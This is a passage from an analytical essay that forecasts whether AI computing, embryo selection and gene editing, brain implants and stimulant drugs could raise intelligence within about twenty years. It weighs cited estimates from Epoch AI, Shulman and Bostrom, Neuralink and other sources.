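Energy sets another limit. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reports that Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. The ideal computer in Carlsmith's report, using only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit per operation, would perform about 250 million times as many operations per joule. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips would take almost sixty years to close that gap.

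Ordinary transistors will reach their limit much sooner, because they spend energy on charging wires and on leakage as well as on erasing bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the best possible chip of the present type would be about 200 times as efficient as the chips then on sale. If efficiency grows 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in about sixteen years, around 2039. This rough estimate suggests that physical limits could slow improvement in chips within the fifteen-to-twenty-year window, a problem that Bostrom's forecast in the 1990s did not face.

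### Power, chips, memory and data

Spending also has limits, and one of the earlier ones is how long a training run can usefully last. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks losing to a shorter one that begins after it. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach this length around 2027. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, puts year-long runs around 2029. If runs stop getting longer, the 5.2-fold growth in the table falls to 3.7-fold unless developers add chips faster.

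In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each possible obstacle, it estimated the largest training run that would still be feasible by then:

| Obstacle | Largest run by 2030, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Delays as signals pass through the network and between chips | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |

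Based on the tightest limit, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, again found that growth could continue to the end of the decade. The report listed a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown.

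Limits on power supply have not yet stopped companies from building larger AI data centers. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

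Larger sites take longer to build, and Epoch AI has argued that this will slow growth because investors must commit more money further ahead of the results. Its example was Meta's Hyperion data centre, which it expected in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, so construction has been faster than it had assumed.

Local politics may be a bigger nuisance. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). They sided against the data centres almost every time. A developer who loses one site can usually find another in a different town or country, so these votes are more likely to add delay and cost than to cap growth.

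Chip production depends on memory as well as processors, because an AI chip sits idle if data does not reach it quickly enough. In 2024, Epoch AI treated fast memory as one of the main constraints on supply. By 2026 the shortage had spread to ordinary products. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of the world's memory capacity, and it forecasts a rise of about 29% in the average price of a smartphone, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). AI companies can outbid phone makers for a while, but new factories take years to build, and in the meantime more expensive memory reduces the amount of computing a dollar buys.

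Data is the hardest obstacle to judge. Epoch AI's estimate counted images, video and audio as well as text. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time as growth in computing slows, and that training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities they already have. If so, it suggests, repeating the progress of the roughly six years since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. The prediction about reasoning looks weaker after AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, but the arithmetic about computing is sound and depends mainly on money.

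### How much more can anyone spend?

The large cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, they would have to fund further growth in spending from savings, loans or new investors.

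The leading developers can increase their computing faster than the industry as a whole for a few years by taking a bigger share of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five, after which they cannot grow much faster than total supply.

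Total supply is already growing more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, but has risen only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To return to fourfold growth with chips improving 49% a year, annual investment would have to rise about 2.7-fold every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030 and exceed today's world output by 2032. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, the present growth in training compute will almost certainly end by the early 2030s.

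Investors could end this growth sooner. The main US index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) attributed the worst day to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. The latest spending figures do not yet show an effect. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but the Anthropic figures run only to the third quarter, before most of the fall in share prices.

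### If spending stopped rising

Suppose that companies went on spending the same amount every year, after inflation. Computing would still grow, because each year's money would buy better chips. The table shows how much, with and without algorithmic progress:

| What keeps improving | Growth in 15 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density only, doubling every ten years | 3 times | 4 times |
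| Performance per dollar, 36% a year | 100 times | 470 times |
| Performance per dollar, 49% a year | 400 times | 2,900 times |
| 49% a year, plus algorithms at 1.5 times a year | 170,000 times | 10 million times |
| 49% a year, plus algorithms at 3 times a year | 6 billion times | 10 trillion times |

The 1.5-fold rate for algorithms comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found less than a hundredfold gain at small scales over eleven years. It is a cautious figure to use if budgets stop growing, since it leaves out gains that appear only in larger runs. The last row assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast as they did while budgets were growing quickly, which is much harder to defend.

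The rows for chips may be too high in the later years. A 2,900-fold gain is far more than the 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu thought ordinary chips could still achieve. If electricity per operation stopped falling, power bills would eventually take up most of a fixed budget. The estimates could also be too low, because some gains need no new technology. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia charges a high margin, and that Google's TPU v6e chip gives about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase, partly because Google pays closer to the cost of production. If budgets grew with a world economy expanding 3% a year, that would add another factor of 1.6 over fifteen years.

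Even the 400-fold increase is roughly what forecasters in the 1990s could expect from Moore's law over fifteen years. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, developers would get the same increase in less than four years.

Most of the growth in training compute over a twenty-year window is likely to come at the beginning. Four more years at the present rate would multiply it by about 600, and better chips alone would then take until about 2046 to produce another 600-fold increase.

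## 2013 onward: embryo selection and gene editing for higher intelligence

The price of reading DNA, like the price of computing, has fallen steeply. Reading a human genome once cost millions of dollars and by 2016 cost about $500, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based mostly on evidence from that time. A simpler test, which checks only the places where people commonly differ, cost about $20. At those prices, researchers could compare the DNA of huge numbers of people with their scores on intelligence tests. The falling prices seemed to provide a trend to extrapolate, which Vinge had lacked when he included biology among his routes to superhuman intelligence in 1993.

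But the trend is in reading DNA. Making anyone more intelligent requires acting on the results, and the only method companies sell so far is embryo selection.

### How embryo selection works

1. **Fertilise several eggs.** A woman takes hormones so that her ovaries release more eggs than usual. A doctor collects them, and a laboratory fertilises them. This is ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF).
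2. **Genotype the embryos.** After a few days, the laboratory removes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA at many places where people differ.
3. **Calculate a polygenic score for each.** This is a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate the effects beforehand from large groups of adults who have given DNA and taken tests.
4. **Choose the highest scorer.** The doctor transfers that embryo to the womb. If no pregnancy follows, the parents try the next one on the list.

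Embryo selection doesn't change any DNA, so parents can only choose the best of the embryos they produce. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* notes that laboratories have tested embryos for single mutations for over two decades. Scoring them for traits that depend on thousands of variants became practical only when accurate genotyping became affordable.

The average benefit, compared with picking an embryo at random, is:

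**expected gain = expected maximum of n standard normal draws × spread among sibling embryos × accuracy of the score**

A standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The larger of two draws averages 0.56, the largest of ten averages 1.54, and the largest of a hundred averages 2.51. The spread is the standard deviation of the embryos' genetic potential, in IQ points. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and that potential, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

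Carl Shulman and Bostrom did this calculation in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assuming a spread of 7.5 points. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had announced the paper as a preprint in *New Paper* (2013). The 7.5 figure follows if genes account for half of the variance in IQ and half of that genetic variance occurs among children of the same parents. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, which gives √(15² × ½ × ½) = 7.5.

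With perfect prediction, selecting the best of two embryos gains about 4 IQ points, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred 19. Going from a hundred embryos to a thousand adds only 5.5 more. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

### Realistic accuracy

Real scores are much less accurate than that. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. They also looked at height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families, and was shorter than the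 family average in five. This is still better than random guessing, which in families of ten would pick the tallest child about three times in 28.

Scores have improved since then. In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics presented a model that uses about 7 million variants. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the model explained about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability in a test on about 40,000 siblings. If all genes together explain 50%, the accuracy is √(0.19 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.62. The formula gives 1.54 × 7.5 × 0.62, or about 7.1 points for the best of ten. Nucleus's own figure is about 7.2.

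Some headlines have used a number twice as large. The 14-point difference in a headline by Komando (2026) is the gap Nucleus expects between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, which Radar Digital gives as 14.3 points. Parents would gain that much only if they would otherwise have picked the lowest one.

Testing siblings, as Nucleus did, matters because a score can predict intelligence among strangers for reasons that have little to do with the brain. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* describes how people choose partners like themselves and pass on culture along with genes, so a variant with no effect can become more common in families whose children do well on tests. Siblings share most of that background, and each inherits a random mix of their parents' variants. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* points out that a company needs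 to get comparisons between siblings right, because its customers are choosing between embryos from one family.

The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection has limited use for traits that vary on a scale, and that the benefit depends on how accurate the score is within families. Even *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of genetic enhancement, expects only about 6 points from the best of ten. The formula gives that result if the score explains about 14% of IQ differences instead of 19%. The table compares the two cases:

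| Embryos | Gain with a perfect score | Score explains 19% of IQ differences | Score explains 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 10.0 |

The apparent accuracy of a genetic score also depends on the intelligence test. Genetic databases often use a quiz that takes a few minutes, and the same person can do noticeably better or worse on another day. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.6, a genetic score that explains 14% of the variation in quiz results would explain about 23% of the variation in underlying ability. This correction is reasonable in principle, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the quiz's reliability.

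Better genetic scores can't add much more to the gain from embryo selection. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that selecting among ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points, and that scores based on common variants could never gain more than about 9. The gain has somewhat more than doubled in the ten years since, so it cannot double again. Cheaper sequencing and faster computers can help bring a score closer to perfect, but they can't raise the gain beyond what a perfect score would give.

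These are also averages, and an individual child could easily turn out differently. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the top scorer of ten embryos has roughly a one in four chance of ending up below the family's average, even with the 19% score.

Losses during IVF also reduce the gain. Patients typically get about five embryos, the best one may not survive freezing, and the next may fail to implant. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* included such losses for two groups of real patients, the 3-point gain shrank to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. The same proportions would reduce Nucleus's 7.2 points to between about 0.9 and 1.6. Younger and more fertile couples would do better, but calculations that assume choosing the best of ten embryos apply to few current IVF patients.

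### What parents can buy

Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025. Particle.news' *Nucleus Genomics Unveils IVF Embryo Ranking by IQ, Health and Traits* gives the price as $5,999 for up to 20 embryos, excluding IVF. *The $25,000 Embryo Audit*, a November 2026 podcast episode about the rival company Herasight, has a much higher price in its title. Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions in December 2026, along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

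In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the ruling also covered height, eye colour and disease risk, and that Nucleus will appeal. The ruling is a good reason to distrust the advertisements, but it does not refute the formula, because choosing embryos by score can raise the average even if the score does not reliably identify the single best one.

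More fundamentally, nobody has followed children chosen in this way and measured their intelligence. Every estimate comes from adults born without selection.

*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes professional medical bodies pushing back against polygenic embryo screening while researchers remain divided. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) advises clinics not to offer the screening, even for disease. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) calls the technology unproven and puts selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. It also objects to IVF undertaken only for screening, because parents might go through repeated cycles, each with medical risks, in search of a better-ranked embryo.

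That advice is not legally binding. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) call federal oversight fragmented and inadequate and want Congress to step in. Britain is much stricter, allowing clinics to test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

### More embryos, or more rounds

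With a score that explains 19%, a couple would need about 40 embryos for an average gain of 10 points. Few couples will get that many from ordinary IVF, because doctors cannot safely collect enough eggs. In an essay for the *Metaculus Journal*, Ryan Beck discusses a forecasting question on whether a genetic technique that can raise IQ by 10 points will be on sale by 2050.

One proposed solution is to make eggs from skin cells. A laboratory would turn the skin cells back into stem cells, multiply them, and guide them through the stages that normally produce eggs in an ovary. Five hundred embryos would raise the expected gain to about 14 IQ points. Testing them would cost about $100,000 at the 2016 price of roughly $200 per embryo. The returns still diminish, and *How to Make Superbabies* calculates that going from 100 embryos to 200 adds only one point.

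*Iterated embryo selection* could achieve much more by repeating the selection entirely in the laboratory. Technicians would sequence embryos, choose the best, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and choose again. Nobody would be born between rounds, so a generation might take months instead of decades. If each round added 7 IQ points, five rounds would add 35.

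The real total would probably be lower. Each round uses up some of the variation the next one depends on. It also reshuffles the chromosomes, which gradually separates the markers in the score from the variants that affect the brain. Cells kept in culture for long periods collect mutations. And if the process starts with a varied group of donors, the final embryos might barely resemble the parents who raise them.

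All of this depends on making reliable eggs and sperm from human stem cells. In 2012, Japanese researchers produced healthy mice from eggs made from mouse stem cells, and by 2016 they could carry out the whole process from stem cell to mature egg in a dish. By 2025, laboratories had turned human stem cells only into immature precursors of eggs and sperm. That September, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a different method, in which they put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, with abnormal chromosomes. This method might one day help infertile couples, but each attempt uses up a donated egg, so it would not provide hundreds of embryos.

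*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* found no cost curve or other regular trend in stem-cell research from which to predict a date. Without such a trend, the growth premise fails for this route. The paper guessed that repeated embryo selection was more than ten years away, possibly several decades, and noted that human cloning had also long been expected but, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

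### Editing many variants

Embryo selection relies on one embryo inheriting many favourable variants by chance. *How to Make Superbabies* compares this to flipping coins and hoping that most come up heads. With gene editing, a laboratory could instead change unfavourable variants to favourable ones one by one, so the gain would not depend on the number of embryos.

If each favourable variant adds a fifth of an IQ point, fifty successful edits would add 10 points, but it is hard to know which variants to edit. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass to a child together, so a polygenic score can work well by counting a harmless marker that sits near the variant responsible. A parent who selects an embryo gets the whole stretch, but editing only the marker has no effect on intelligence. If one in four of the chosen variants is the real cause, gaining 10 points would take two hundred edits.

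More edits also mean more chances of damage. Editing tools sometimes change the wrong part of the genome, or change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. The edits were uneven even though he had targeted only one gene. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. Many countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2015 the US Congress began using its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering such trials.

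Editing adults' genes would avoid the ban on heritable changes. It would also avoid the wait for a child to grow up, which makes it the most interesting genetic method over a twenty-year period. It is also the hardest, because the editing tools would have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons without provoking the immune system and make many changes in each cell. Some variants affect intelligence by guiding brain growth, so changing them in an adult may have no effect.

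Doctors have made progress with simpler cases. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease with a gene edit they had developed within months for his particular mutation. The treatment corrected one mutation in the liver, a relatively easy organ to reach. Making hundreds of small changes across a healthy person's brain would be a much larger undertaking, and regulators would accept far less risk because the patient would have no disease to cure.

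### Side effects, ancestry and fairness

Many genes affect more than one trait, and ASRM warns that selecting for one trait may unintentionally change others. The usual reply is that parents can weigh several scores together. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* adds that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with less disease, so the side effects may be mostly good. This is a fair answer for traits that researchers have measured, but a harm that appears only at sixty, or that no one thought to measure, could go unnoticed for decades. Strong repeated selection would make such a harm more likely.

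Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the database. Most of the data come from adults of Western European origin, and Nucleus tested its model on siblings of European ancestry. If a score kept only 60% of its accuracy in another group, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.1 points to 4.3. Researchers can fix much of this by recruiting volunteers of more varied ancestry, but that takes money and years, and early customers would get unequal results.

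ASRM notes that insurers do not cover polygenic screening, so only people who can pay for it have access, which could widen existing inequalities. Defenders can reply that new technologies usually start out expensive and that governments could subsidise this one. Genotyping will probably become very cheap, but the cost of IVF will be harder to reduce because it needs surgery, drugs and skilled staff. Many women who could conceive without IVF would also refuse it.

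Other critics would object even if the service were free and accurate. Waters and colleagues argue that embryo screening stigmatises disability and erodes unconditional love for children. Fechtel argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) that screening pressures parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. ASRM worries that parents might steer a child toward whatever the scores predicted. Supporters answer that parents already shape their children through schools and upbringing, and that reproductive choices belong to the family. ASRM accepts that patients' autonomy matters but says it is not enough to justify widespread use of an unsettled technology.

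The public seems more open to embryo selection than doctors are. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. These results suggest that demand would grow if the service became cheap and easy, though they don't settle the ethical question.

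### Waiting for children to grow up

Embryo selection would be slow even without these problems. A child conceived in 2027 will turn twenty in about 2048, and only people who have already been born will be twenty by the end of 2046, twenty years from now. The first baby chosen with polygenic scores was born in 2020 and will turn twenty in 2040, but few such babies were born in the early years, and the scores were weaker then.

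Twenty is also young for the kind of work that forecasters have in mind. Scientists often finish a doctorate at about 28, an age the child conceived in 2027 would reach in 2056. Two decades of embryo selection could therefore produce a small first group of adults, but very little research by them. If chips improved by 49% a year from 2027 to 2048, the same money would buy about 4,300 times as much computing.

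The delay also slows research. Researchers can check a polygenic score quickly on adult siblings, but they can't find out how selection affected a child until that child grows up. AI might speed up the laboratory work on scores, eggs and editing, but it would not make children grow up faster. A breakthrough in repeated selection in 2035 would therefore produce its first twenty-year-olds in about 2056.

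The long-run effect could still be considerable. If a tenth of all parents used selection and their children each gained a full 7 IQ points, the average IQ of that generation would rise by only 0.7 points. But about four times as many of the selected children would have an IQ above 145 as without selection, which would increase the total number of such people by nearly a third. If exceptional scientists matter as much to progress as Shulman and Bostrom supposed, this increase would be valuable in the second half of the century. Before 2046, a genetic method could add much to research only if it worked on people who are already alive.

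## 2016 onward: implants, drugs and AI assistants for adults

Implants, drugs and software act on adults, so researchers can see their effects within days or months rather than two decades. Implants have attracted the boldest predictions. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Vance's *The Merge*, the hope behind the company is that human and artificial intelligence will eventually become one. Today's implants are brain–computer interfaces that help paralysed people type, speak and move a cursor.

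### How an implant reads intended speech

When a neuron fires, it produces a voltage pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode can detect the pulse, and a few hundred electrodes can record many neurons at once. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. This region still works in many paralysed people. When they try to move a hand or say a word, its neurons fire in distinctive patterns, although the signal no longer reaches the muscles properly.

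A program called a decoder learns what the patterns mean. To train one for a cursor, the user tries to move toward targets in known positions while the program matches the firing patterns to directions and speeds. Speech takes more steps. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a system for a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement:

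1. **Record.** As he tries to speak, 256 electrodes pick up activity in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech.
2. **Estimate the sounds.** Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network calculates how likely he is to be attempting each sound of English.
3. **Choose the words.** A language model finds the likeliest sentence, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
4. **Display and speak.** The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them aloud.

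He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, roughly a third of conversational speed. He rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct, fixed another 13% himself, and judged 26% mostly correct. Results were better on sentences he read from a screen, where the decoder got more than 99% of the words right when he tried to speak aloud at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed them silently at about 50.

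This man's speech carries about five bits per second, assuming one bit per letter of English. Useful restoration has therefore needed much less than the 100 bits per second that Vinge suggested.

### The companies in 2026

Neuralink's implant has electrodes on fine threads, which a robot sews into the motor cortex, and it transmits the signals wirelessly. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's studies and that people with ALS may be eligible for the new trial. Neuralink's waiting list has passed 10,000, according to zhangguanghua (2026), in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*.

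Several competitors focus on language. Paradromics, an American company, gave its first long-term participant a fully implanted device in June 2026, and by September she was using it to talk to her grandchildren by phone. In October the FDA let the company recruit across the United States. The Chinese company StairMed announced in December that its implant had reached more than 80 Chinese characters a minute with over 95% accuracy. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard. One user typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of them.

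Other devices do less but are easier to implant or closer to ordinary use. Synchron threads its electrodes through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but lets users do little more than click, according to Live in the Future. The same site reports that in March 2026 China approved the sale of Neuracle's implant, which lets people with spinal injuries operate a robotic glove.

### Scoring a cursor in bits

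Researchers compare cursor implants with a game in which the user clicks on highlighted squares in a grid. They calculate the score, or achieved bitrate, like this:

**bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds**

N is the number of squares. The formula subtracts 1 from N because it treats the grid as a keyboard with one key reserved for deleting. A wrong selection cancels a correct one because a typist would need another keystroke to delete the error.

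Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, an online version of the test, uses a 35-by-35 grid of 1,225 squares. A user who makes 47 net correct selections a minute scores log₂(1,224) × 47 ÷ 60, or about 8 bits per second. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Noland Arbaugh, the company's first participant, had reached 8.0 by May 2024, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse.

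His progress also shows how much an implant's performance depends on software. In the weeks after the operation, some of the threads pulled out of his brain, and his rate fell to about 2. Engineers brought it back to 8 by improving the decoder and the interface. Musk later said that only 10% to 15% of the electrodes had been working.

Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reports that a Neuralink participant had scored 11.32 by October 2026. Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to handle day-to-day signal drift. Some users now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. The company also demonstrated a cursor that jumps to the predicted target.

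An earlier study, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested three people in 2017. Their scores appear in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the usual range for a mouse:

| Year | User | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
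| 2006 | Users in Nordmann's example | 0.7 |
| 2017 | Three participants | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 |
| 2024 | Neuralink's first participant | 8.0 |
| 2026 | Card and colleagues' participant | 2.9 |
| 2026 | Neuralink's record | 11.3 |
| | Able-bodied people with a mouse | 8 to 10 |

Laboratories use different tasks, so small differences in their scores mean little. For example, counting left, right and middle clicks as separate choices raises the score for the same 47 selections from 8 to 9.3.

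These figures support Nordmann's warning about extrapolation. After the twentyfold rise in his four-year example, the best rate took twenty years to rise another seventeenfold. He also quoted a 2002 report from two US government bodies that described a future in which brain links would replace speech whenever people needed to communicate faster, but speech is still faster than any of these implants.

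In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), Musk made a much bolder forecast. He expected rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit per second in five years. Going from 8 bits per second to a million in that time would take 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months. In the first two years or so after his forecast, the record rose by half a doubling. Since 2017 it has doubled about every six years.

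### Can an implant beat a healthy brain?

Neuralink's record for clicking squares is already slightly higher than most people score with a mouse, so the implant exceeds normal ability in one narrow sense. But clicking faster does not improve a person's decisions about what to click. To augment intelligence, an implant would have to improve thinking or remove something that limits it, and Musk believes slow communication limits it. Fortune (2024) reports his view that AI will get "bored" with people who communicate at a few bits per second.

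*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, gives a good reason to doubt that a faster connection would help. It estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. A very fast typist, for example, manages 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in tasks as different as memorising cards and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. If people cannot make choices faster than this, an implant that transmits their choices cannot go much faster either.

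Their critics have good points about the brain as a whole. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the estimate leaves out the continuous, mostly unconscious control of the body. Other ways of counting also give higher numbers. Live in the Future cites an analysis that puts speech at 39 bits per second, while the typist's method gives about 13 for ordinary conversation. The higher figure is adjusted much less for context, which lets a listener guess many of the words.

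In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, accepts that perception and behaviour are limited to less than 50 bits per second. He mainly disputes the suggestion that implants therefore need little data. His objection is reasonable, because a decoder may need a great deal of noisy neural data to recover a few bits of intention accurately and without delay. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its own device, but that figure measures what the hardware can carry, not how fast a person can think of things to say. Even 50 bits per second is twenty thousand times less than a megabit per second.

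Sending information into the brain faces a different problem, which is that healthy eyes already supply far more information than anyone can act on. Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would send camera images to the visual cortex as electrical pulses, so that blind people see points of light. Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first operation was imminent. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*, he thinks the implant might eventually give "superhuman vision". It could let people see infrared light, for example.

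A memory implant would be closer to real augmentation. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that they had improved patients' recall by about 35% by stimulating the hippocampus, which helps form memories, with patterns based on each patient's own brain activity. The patients already had electrodes in their brains because of epilepsy, which often damages memory, so this too may have been repair rather than augmentation.

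Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, wants to give an implant to an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030. Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* reports that he imagines users speaking silently to an AI model, but a healthy person can already talk to a phone at 160 words a minute without brain surgery. The 2030 date is also hard to reconcile with Musk's condition that thousands of people first use the implants safely for years. At the end of 2026, the number of users is in the thirties. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* describes a way to decode typed sentences without surgery, which would remove the main risk, but it decodes words the typist has already chosen. The evidence supports a forecast that brain interfaces will make paralysed people's lives much better within twenty years, but gives little reason to expect that they will make healthy people smarter.

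### Stimulant drugs and brain stimulation

Drugs are far easier to try. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for a sleep disorder, improved it by 0.12, and d-amphetamine had no clear effect. On a scale like that of IQ, the two gains would be about 3 and 2 points. But the tests measured abilities such as memory and attention, which are only parts of intelligence, and the benefit lasts only until the drug wears off.

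The drugs can worsen performance on harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people puzzles that involved fitting the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On each of the three drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but found less valuable solutions. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

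A trial with 39 chess players found something similar. Those who took methylphenidate or modafinil thought longer about their moves and lost more games on time, so their overall results did not improve, although they scored better in the games they finished within the time limit. The drugs may therefore help someone who needs to concentrate and has plenty of time, but they will not produce an intellect far above the present range. Doctors have prescribed methylphenidate since the 1950s, so these are unlikely to be the weak early results of a fast-improving technology.

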